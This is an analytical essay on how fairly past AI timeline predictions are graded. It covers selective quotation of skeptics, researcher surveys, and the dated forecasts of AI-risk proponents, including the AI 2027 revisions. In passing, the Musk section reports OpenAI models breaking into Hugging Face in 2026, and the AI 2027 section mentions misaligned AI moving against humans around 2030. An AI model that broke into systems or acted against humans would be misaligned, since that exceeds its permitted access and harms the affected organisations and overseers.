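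Graders will inevitably know the current state of AI, but it is easy to keep them from knowing who made each prediction. An organiser could remove the names from statements by Brooks, Ng, Kurzweil and Musk, shuffle the statements and ask people to mark them without knowing which side each came from. Famous phrases would identify some of the speakers, so the organiser would have to paraphrase Ng's Mars comparison, preferably with a second person checking that the meaning hadn't changed.

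Using several graders doesn't reduce the errors they share. The 2019 Kurzweil exercise had about 29 assessments per statement, so a typical disagreement of 0.97 points shrinks to an uncertainty of about 0.18 points in the average. But if all the graders find the outcome more foreseeable than it was, averaging their marks won't remove that hindsight bias. It would be better to recruit people who disagree about AI risk, publish their individual marks and look at the statements on which they differ most.

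All the graders share hindsight bias, and Roese and Vohs recommend reducing it by asking people to think of other explanations for what happened. Before marking anything, a grader could be asked to describe how AI might plausibly have stalled after 2014, for example because larger networks stopped improving or investors lost patience. The evidence for this is mixed, since Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Their result combines different methods, though, and the exercise takes a grader only a few minutes.

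## Whose words get quoted

Hiding names and recruiting graders who disagree won't help much if somebody has picked unrepresentative statements for them to mark. Defenders of the skeptics say critics do this all the time, quoting Brooks on "centuries" and Ng on Mars while leaving out the many researchers who said something milder. We can test the charge by checking whom particular critics quote, and then what the rest of the field thought.

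### Whom the critics quote

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a well-known attack on confident long timelines, cites three pessimists, none of whom worked on AI. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Ernest Rutherford called net energy from atoms "moonshine" in 1933. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) also tells the Rutherford story and adds that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day of Rutherford's remark.

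Yudkowsky doesn't name the AI researchers he criticises. He describes a conference panel where most of the "famous AI luminaries" agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One was a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking any, and the other was a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. He also lists reasons that heads of AI labs give in popular articles for thinking AGI is far off, such as how hard their own work is, but he doesn't cite the articles. Because the essay hardly quotes any AI skeptics, it can't be charged with picking extreme quotations, but readers also can't check whether it describes the skeptics fairly.

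The essay also cites the 2016 survey of AI researchers, and gives both the shorter wait they predicted for tasks and the much longer one for occupations. A critic who quoted only the longer wait would make the typical researcher sound like Brooks. Yudkowsky thinks the gap shows that people were saying what sounded respectable. Commenters on the essay suggested instead that the people asked about occupations had already given dates for four particular jobs and for one they expected to be especially late, so they may have put "all occupations" later still to be consistent.

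The charge of selective quotation fits other critics better. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark introduces the people he calls techno-skeptics with Ng's Mars comparison, and also names Brooks as one. Montgomery's 2023 article is about the same comparison. But Todd's 2026 essay on how people underestimated AI cites a large survey of researchers. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, which MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the World Economic Forum in December 2014, names no skeptics. It begins with what the most-cited AI scientists had told Müller and Bostrom, and warns against confident claims in either direction.

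Some critics also exaggerated what skeptics had said, or quoted them accurately but misleadingly, and their own readers corrected them. The forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* had "disses" in its title until readers objected that this overstated what Ng had said. A post on LessWrong about Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research, is now called *(misleading title removed)*. Its author first defended the old title by pointing out that the two had spoken of "science fiction", then offered to change it and to add the paragraphs that readers thought were missing.

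### The pessimists who were right

We remember the predictions of Wright, Fermi and Rutherford because they turned out to be wrong. Suppose leading experts call each of 100 technologies "decades away", and five arrive within five years. A writer could quote only the five experts who were wrong, and every story would be true, but the other 95 were right that their technologies would not arrive soon. A reader needs to know about all 100 predictions to judge how far to trust the next expert.

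Yudkowsky grants that people who said flight was decades away were sometimes right, and argues that not knowing how to do something feels the same fifty years beforehand as two years beforehand. If so, we learn almost nothing from the expert's opinion. In the example, the chance that a technology is close is 5% before anyone asks the experts, and it stays at 5% if they say "decades" about all 100. If they had recognised one of the five as close, hearing "decades" would lower the chance to about 4% (4 out of 99). So the stories are a good reason not to feel reassured when an expert says "decades", but not a reason to think the technology is near.

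AI has had successful pessimists, but hardly anyone quotes them. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the funder Open Philanthropy, found several in the original sources. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At a panel in 1961, Marvin Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked "how long do we have to wait?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI's early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged him remarkably prescient for an outsider and more accurate than the experts who founded the field.

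Even Shannon is easy to quote selectively. In the same 1963 article, he wrote that prophecies about technology, "more often than not, are far too conservative", because people extend trends in a straight line when progress is exponential. An AI-risk proponent could quote that sentence as easily as a skeptic could quote the other.

### What surveys found before 2015

Surveys are a better guide to the field than famous remarks, although their questions and respondents differ a great deal.

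| Survey | Answers | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie's poll, 1972 | About 62 | Intelligence at adult human level | About 4 in 10 said more than 50 years |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said more than 50 years, 41% never |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Passing a Turing test | Even odds by 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | Even odds by 2050 |
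| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | HLMI | Even odds by 2040 |
| The most-cited AI authors among them | 29 | HLMI | Even odds by 2050 |

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists in 1973. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% of them expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as percentages of 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25, but these add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. Anyone who takes them for percentages will think only a quarter of respondents were in the most pessimistic group, when about 40% were.

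That group, the largest in the poll, was right by nearly every definition of AGI, since the fifty years ended in 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* pointed out that the respondents' median predicted wait was longer than in almost all later surveys, although histories of AI usually describe the period as wildly optimistic. But the poll was crude. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie barely described his method, and there seems to have been no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years had to round up or down.

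The 2006 vote at AI@50 is the best evidence that a very long horizon was a normal opinion among AI researchers. The meeting marked the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, and the voters included many prominent researchers as well as graduate students and a few theorists. Four in five of them thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence", or would never do it. Asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, 29% chose "within the next 100 years or more" and 21% chose "never", so Michael Jordan's remark that understanding the brain would take decades or centuries would have been an ordinary view there.

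"Every other aspect" is a very demanding standard. Someone could vote "never" because they thought a machine would never feel grief, and still expect machines to do most human jobs by 2040.

Müller and Bostrom asked about jobs and got much earlier dates, partly because of whom they asked. Attendees of two AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, the same as for the whole survey, while the other three groups gave 2048, 2050 and 2050. This is why the paper's summary gives "around 2040–2050", and why a critic who says that experts expected HLMI by 2040 is mostly quoting AGI enthusiasts.

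The medians also hide the strongest doubters. When asked which approaches would help produce HLMI, nearly 18% of respondents ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim". Only 4% said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, so some of the 18% must have been careless or meant something milder. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages.

Brooks and Ng were very pessimistic compared with the 2012–13 respondents, but not unusual compared with the voters of 2006. Researchers also did not generally move towards earlier dates in the next few years. *Forecasting AI Progress* puts even odds at 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2019 one, and people who answered both times moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

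### Moderate skeptics in their own words

In 2008 Horvitz, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Ng, Etzioni and Dietterich. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, and gave no dates. In the next sentence they said the panelists nevertheless saw value in more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems will do. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that people could study how likely one was.

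A LessWrong post announcing the report quoted the panel's skepticism and its proposal to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, but replaced everything in between, including the sentence about research, with an ellipsis. The panel was dismissive, and its report mentions scientists' "overall comfort" about these outcomes. But in the omitted sentence the panel recommended part of what the 2015 open letter later called for, and without it the panelists sound as if they thought there was nothing to study.

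In *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, recalled that most participants in 2008–09 saw "no high urgency for immediate action". Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. He thought this was starting to solve the symbol grounding problem, on which Brooks saw little progress. Selman also admitted that the field had not predicted the success of neural networks. Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces Stanford's long-term study of AI back to the panel.

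Toby Walsh, who signed the open letter, is the moderate skeptic whose forecast is easiest to score. In *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (2015), he remarked that researchers had been saying "another 30 or 40 years" for the last 30 or 40 years, and that he and most of his colleagues would still say it. He was talking about AI that might threaten society's future, which his estimate puts between 2045 and 2055. If it arrives in 2040, his dates will have been 5 to 15 years too late, and anyone who said "centuries" will have been wrong by far more.

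Yann LeCun gave a similar but vaguer date three years after Brooks's essay. Castellanos (2017) reports in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* that LeCun said researchers were still decades from machines as intelligent as people. By most definitions of AGI, that prediction is still unresolved.

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, expected AI to be deeply beneficial in the long run, but they also identified five kinds of risk. WinBuzzer lists these as bugs, cyber attacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared control between people and machines, and effects on the economy. The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" is a machine that follows instructions too literally, like a self-driving car that runs over pedestrians because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible. This is very close to Russell's warning about badly chosen objectives.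 Dietterich and Horvitz took the risks seriously and wanted "ongoing and vigilant attention" to both near-term and longer-term problems.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, objected in particular to Bostrom's idea that making an AI behave ethically is especially difficult. If AGI arrived tomorrow, that would not refute his objection, so he does not belong on a list of failed predictions about when AGI would arrive.

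AI-risk proponents engaged with Davis. MIRI answered him in February 2015, and *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, written by an effective altruist, called his review refreshing and said that Bostrom's side needed more intelligent criticism. This counts against the idea that they only ever picked easy targets. Moderates like Davis seem to have dropped out of the discussion later, when people began looking back for failed predictions.

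### Why doubters seldom give dates

Most of the moderate skeptics never named a year, and this affects every collection of predictions. Anders Sandberg, who ran the 2011 poll with Bostrom, calls it a "publication bias" in technology forecasts. Pessimists may not answer because they think a technology is impossible or irrelevant, or they may be reluctant to state a time scale because they find it so uncertain. Müller and Bostrom tried to counter this in their survey invitation, which asked people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise was futile.

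The best-known collection, which Brooks relied on, is in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It started from 257 predictions that two researchers had found in literature published since 1950. Only 95 included a timeline for AI's arrival, 62 from experts and 33 from others. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

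Of the 62 experts, 21 predicted AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Only seven of the 95 dates fell after 2100. But the collection could include only people willing to name a date, so the small number of late dates doesn't show that few researchers shared Brooks's view. If the 41% of AI@50 voters who said "never" had written articles, they would have left no date to collect.

The midpoint rule can also classify an undecided person as a skeptic. John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, told Michie in April 1972 that AI more intelligent than people might take five hundred years, or only five. The midpoint of that range is 252 years, or 2224. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is √(5 × 500) = 50 years, or 2022. McCarthy meant that nobody knew, because the fundamental discoveries had not yet been made, but the first calculation makes him look like Brooks,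 and the logarithmic one makes him look like a fairly accurate forecaster.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much like the rest, and suspected that recent forecasters were making the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a selection effect in this comparison. A ten-year forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012, but a fifty-year forecast could not, so a list of failures contains mostly short forecasts, however many long ones people made. Any collection of failed AGI predictions has the same problem.

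AI Impacts also compared public statements with the 1972 poll. In a later version of the collection, all six statements from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, whereas the poll's median was 50 years. Optimists were apparently more eager to publish, as one would expect from Sandberg's argument. Armstrong and colleagues mention the same possibility in a footnote.

Muehlhauser then looked at who had made the 65 individual forecasts in a version of this collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel did in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for 46 of the 65, or about 70%. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, which MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers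 who knew the machine-learning community better might have found quite different forecasts. He directed MIRI when it gathered much of this material, so he had no obvious motive to criticize it.

### The quotations used against the optimists

People who mock early AI researchers for their optimism have quoted selectively, much as critics of the skeptics have. They often quote Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found that, in the surrounding passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. He concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like HLMI.

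That is only a partial defence of Simon. In the passage, he separates what machines would be able to do "technologically" from the jobs that people would keep "economically". He based the second part on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work in which machines have the smallest lead, so people could still have jobs even if machines were better at everything. Simon did not expect mass unemployment, but he still seems to have thought that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980. His 1957 prediction that a computer would be chess champion within ten years is clearer, and it was thirty years too early.

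The other frequently quoted prediction is less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Even so, Armstrong and Sotala's paper cites the article on its first page as an example of someone claiming that AI would arrive soon.

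Minsky's real statements were also optimistic. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The 1967 prediction failed, but a generation is several times as long as the three to eight years in the *Life* quotation. A grader who uses that quotation will correctly judge Minsky wrong but greatly exaggerate his error. Quoting Ng's Mars comparison without his "I don't know" has a similar effect.

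People who worry about AI risk have made the same complaint about their critics. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, found that misreadings of Bostrom and of the people who endorsed him "abound". In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, MIRI objected that Davis had attributed to Bostrom the claim that intelligence is more or less easy to achieve, when Bostrom never called it easy.

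### Why critics grade famous claims anyway

Critics of the skeptics can reply that they never meant their quotations to represent the average researcher. Brooks and Ng reached far more people than a questionnaire did, and told them what to do about AI. Soon after Ng's interview, a commenter on the forum thread predicted that his remark would push AI risk slightly back towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about". If prominent claims had that effect, it matters whether they were right, even if few colleagues agreed. The AAAI panel also wanted experts to reassure the public, and experts who do so should expect others to check their claims later.

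This is a good reason to grade Brooks and Ng, but it limits what the grades can show. A critic who finds that Brooks was wrong has learned about Brooks and the advice many readers heard. The critic can't conclude that "AI experts" were wrong by centuries, as headlines easily imply, because the typical respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey expected HLMI within about thirty years.

A defender who answers every criticism of Brooks by citing Walsh makes the opposite mistake, because Walsh's moderation doesn't make Brooks's forecast any better. If fame is the reason for grading a claim, the most famous warnings about AI need grading too.

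### A fairer sample

A fair grader would start with a sampling frame, a full list of the people whose predictions will be graded, and would choose it without looking at anyone's opinions. The list could be the 25 members of the AAAI panel, or the hundred most-cited AI authors of 2013, whom Müller and Bostrom contacted. The grader would then search for everything each person said about the future of AI between, say, 2008 and 2015. The record would also include the people who said nothing or gave no date, who are missing from existing collections.

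When few people answer a survey, the missing answers can matter more than the ones received. Of the hundred most-cited authors, 29 replied, and about 15 of them gave even odds of HLMI by 2050 or earlier. Depending on what the other 71 thought, the number among all hundred could be anywhere from about 15 to about 86. Later surveys also have many nonrespondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a response rate of 15% for its 2023 survey, compared with 4% for another survey of researchers that received press coverage. AI Impacts also tried to measure whether the people who answered differed from those who didn't, which would be more useful than a slightly higher response rate.

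The grader also needs a rule for people who spoke several times. Ng's comparison exists in versions with and without a number, and Etzioni gave different time scales for different events. Counting every appearance would give the most weight to whoever gave the most interviews. A fairer rule would be to count each person once for each event, use the fullest version of the statement, and print the sentences around it. Armstrong and colleagues warn against stretching an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own, a trick that Schopenhauer described. Someone from the other side should therefore check the wording before anyone assigns a mark.

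A grader should report marks for the most influential statements separately from marks for the field as a whole. One way is to rank statements from the same years by how many people read or heard them, then grade the top twenty from skeptics and the top twenty from AI-risk proponents. Brooks and Ng would probably be near the top of the skeptics' list, while Davis might not appear on it.

It is easy to leave future graders a better record than the one from 2014. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested regularly asking machine-learning researchers what they are confident AI will not achieve within a given number of years. A doubter who would never name a date for AGI might well answer that question, and a grader could check the answer within a few years.

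## The dates that AI-risk proponents gave

People were warning about advanced AI long before Brooks and Ng told the public not to worry, and several of them named dates that have now passed. Irving Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, is an early example. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) stressed the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine and suggested starting an association to deal with them. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA that superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era. Shane Legg of DeepMind called AI his number one risk for this century in a 2011 interview with Alexander Kruel.

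The table lists their main dated predictions and those of Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Hinton. Good's wording comes from the originals that Muehlhauser tracked down, and Yudkowsky's comes from the early essays that Ben Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest scientific problems; "my guess" is 1978 | 1978 | Failed |
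| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" "within the twentieth century" | 2000 | Failed |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 2004 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" | 2023 | Probably failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A case for superhuman AI in "the first third of the next century" | About 2033 | Open |
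| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" | 2010 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His team's AI passes human level in 2005–2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | 2020 | Failed |
| Legg, 2011 and 2023 | Even odds of AGI by 2028 | 2028 | Open |
| Musk, 2014 | Risk of something seriously dangerous within five years, "10 years at most" | 2024 | Failed on the natural reading |
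| Musk, 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | 2025 | Failed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human "next year" | 2025 | Failed by most definitions |
| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than all humans combined by 2029 | 2029 | Open |
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2043 | Open |

In 1959 Good also guessed that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. That range ended in 1989. In 1962 he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with a baby's intelligence to cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a few percent more than that. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 2014 Brooks used a lizard comparison to argue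 that AI had hardly started.

Good claimed a probability of only a little over 50% for the twentieth century, so that miss alone is weak evidence about his calibration. But he gave four dates in eleven years, and all four were too early.

Vinge's essay needs two scores, because his thirty years ran out in 2023 but his outer limit of 2030 is still ahead. Even the first score is arguable, because he predicted the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and someone could say that the necessary computers existed by 2023. *Excerpts from The Spike* traces the range of 2005 to 2030 to a guess that computers a hundred or a thousand times better than those of the day might be enough to match a brain. If the brain also computes inside its cells, computers would need to be more like a million times better, which would take longer.

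Legg's forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so it can't fail in the way that Good's forecast failed in 2000. *AI Prediction Scorecard* lists Legg's forecast as pending. He also gave Kruel a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050, and a grader will learn more from those dates.

Musk has the worst recent record of the group. He made the 2014 prediction in an Edge.org comment that soon disappeared. Nothing on the scale he seemed to mean had happened by November 2024. A lenient grader who allowed the two years of grace that Armstrong gave Kurzweil could count the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though a break-in at one company is far smaller than what Musk seemed to predict. The 2020 prediction was milder than it looks in the table. He told The New York Times that it didn't mean everything would go to hell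 in five years, only that things would get "unstable or weird". In 2026 he predicted that AI would exceed all human intelligence combined in 2031, two years later than he had said before.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. Misaligned AI in the scenario could move against humans as early as 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

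*AI 2027*'s authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI (their mode), but their medians were later. People often mistake the mode for the date they expected. The medians were later because AGI can't arrive much sooner than the year after a forecast, but it could arrive decades later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the medians for two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. AGI here means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

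| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
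| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The oldest figures are rough. Lifland guessed the 2070 figure from a 30% chance that Kokotajlo had given for 2040. Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast was about a "point of no return", not AGI.

In the winter of 2025–26, when the authors moved their medians to later dates, The Guardian and other newspapers reported that they had postponed their prediction. The newspapers compared the old mode with a new median, which made the delay look about a year longer than it was. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In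 November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Since 2022, Kokotajlo's medians have moved later and then earlier. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by a total of 29 years, which suggests he was reacting too slowly.

None of these forecasts has failed yet, and one condition could make it hard to tell if they do. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) specified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which their earlier forecasts had left unclear. The condition is sensible for people who campaign for a slowdown, but if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, a grader will have to work out how much of the delay was due to policy. Parts of the scenario have already proved wrong. It had China bringing its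 AI projects together by mid-2026, which AI Futures Project marks as a miss.

Two other predicted dates are close. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, who guessed that by December 2026 the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms would "probably be closed". That seems unlikely, since Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August. Anthropic, which sells AI and also warns about its risks, forecast extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected this forecast to be clearly proved wrong by mid-2027, and found it hard to tell whether the company meant a chance above 50%. Redwood Research also works on AI risk, so the proponents don't share one timeline.

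### Near dates from people who weren't warning

Other people made many of the failed predictions held against AI-risk proponents. Grady's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* collects dated forecasts about AI for "neither ridicule nor vindication". In a version with 34 entries, 20 were past their dates. Only six of those 20 came from AI-risk proponents: two each from Yudkowsky and Musk, and one each from Good and Vinge.

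Most of the other predictions came from people who looked forward to AI or were building it. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, said in 2005 that he would be surprised if genuinely intelligent machines took more than fifteen years. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg wanted Facebook's AI to beat people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. Kurzweil is also in this group because he mainly promised benefits, and his date for human-level AI, 2029, has not yet arrived. The archive also includes Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could soon automate most mental tasks that take a person less than a second.

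The archive also lists a prediction that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky, who denied making it. It has no entries for people who said AGI was centuries away, because it collects predicted arrival dates. Anyone who used it as a sample of all failed AI predictions would conclude that they fail only by being too early.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI had not replaced radiologists by 2021, and the United States has more of them now than in 2016. The forecast is fair evidence about his judgment of how fast AI spreads through a profession. But Hinton began warning the public about AI only in 2023, so the forecast is not evidence about whether AI-risk proponents raise false alarms.

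The same rule should apply to Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast, which got the date wrong. His institute was then trying to build AGI and later turned to warning about it, so he was forecasting as a builder, much as Moravec was.

### Do Yudkowsky's early misses matter?

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that people, especially newcomers to the field, might be deferring to him too much. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence, and that people should therefore give his estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had studied the subject at length.

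Garfinkel's first example is the 1999 essay, in which Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought its deliberate misuse virtually certain, so that civilisation would either build superintelligence first or wipe itself out. Garfinkel finds this very similar to Yudkowsky's later view of AI, because both predict near-certain doom, soon, from a technology that most experts worried about much less. The second example is the 2001 forecast. Yudkowsky explained elsewhere that his real guess had been 2008 to 2015, and that he widened it until dates outside the range seemed unlikely. That makes the miss worse, since even the wider range was wrong.

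The third example, from a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, has no predicted date. Yudkowsky imagined a small team with a few deep insights creating "a brain in a box in a basement", which would rewrite its own code and rapidly overtake the world. Hanson thought this underrated the importance of computing power and accumulated knowledge. AI has since needed enormous amounts of computing and data, which fits Hanson's view better. However, Garfinkel notes that Hanson had praised Cyc, which now looks like a dead end.

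Garfinkel acknowledged that he chose the examples because they were bad, that he expected a fairer selection to look better, and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty in 1999. Yudkowsky has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel replied that twenty isn't all that young, and that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he discussed his failure to see the danger of AI and not his overconfidence about dates.

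The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the conclusion, arguing that people who break new ground nearly always have a mixed record and that those with a clean record have mostly avoided big claims. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought readers should correct for that and still take his ideas seriously. If Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be about a key claim, correcting for that will rarely change which research a funder supports.

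Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the exact probability can matter enormously. Suppose a funder is considering work to prevent extinction from a pandemic. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, that work matters in only one future in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, the work matters in half of them and is 5,000 times as valuable.

Ngo is right about where to look for ideas, and Shah is right about how to use a number. Yudkowsky's early failed predictions are a good reason to distrust his certainty, but not to ignore his arguments, which readers can check without knowing who made them. Garfinkel later said he would either drop the claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

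### A search for false alarms

If AI-risk proponents had often predicted disasters that didn't happen, critics should be able to list them. Around the start of 2025, a writer who shares the proponents' worries looked for such predictions. The writer first checked five published accusations that proponents had cried wolf, and none cited a specific prediction. The writer also asked on Twitter for specific predictions that had since been disproved, and received none.

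It did produce some weaker candidates:

- The Future Society, a nonprofit, had proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations, although companies had already released larger ones harmlessly.
- The protest group StopAI had reportedly said that every model above the same size risked causing extinction. The writer couldn't confirm this.
- OpenAI had delayed its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, but over misinformation and similar misuse, not catastrophe.

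The writer was right not to count a proposed rule as a prediction. If a rule does a thousandth as much harm as the disaster it might prevent, it is worth having at any risk above 0.1%, and one harmless model is little evidence about whether the risk was that high. Still, anyone who proposes the rule implies that the risk is above some minimum, and a long run of harmless models would be evidence against that.

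The search was weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, and the writer admits that followers mostly took the same side. People answering a Twitter post are also more likely to remember recent statements than old ones, and the search turned up neither Yudkowsky's 1999 essay nor Musk's 2014 comment. Those two come closest to failed predictions of catastrophe by a given date, but Yudkowsky gave a date for the arrival of nanotechnology, not for extinction, and Musk gave one only for a risk.

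The test was also narrow, because it left out missed dates for AGI, which are most of the failures in the table above. And proponents can hardly fail a test of dated catastrophes if they avoid giving dates, as Yudkowsky later did. The writer said this refusal was either to Yudkowsky's credit or a huge cop-out, depending on one's point of view. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, says that reviewers of the first version advised removing the dates, in case they encouraged governments to race for AI. Even with the date restored, "possible before 2030" will be true whatever happens.

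The search suggests that dated predictions of AI catastrophe are rare, but not that proponents forecast well. Critics who say such predictions are common should quote some. To their credit, the writer set a deadline for their own side, saying critics could fairly accuse it of crying wolf if AI able to disempower humanity hadn't emerged within ten years at most.

### Bostrom's later dates

People could warn about AI risk without expecting AGI soon. In 1998, Bostrom set out a case for superhuman AI by about 2033, based on estimates of the brain's processing power and of when computers would match it. By 2014, he put more weight on late dates than the experts he had surveyed did, and he thought the 10% chance they gave of no human-level machine intelligence by 2075 was too low.

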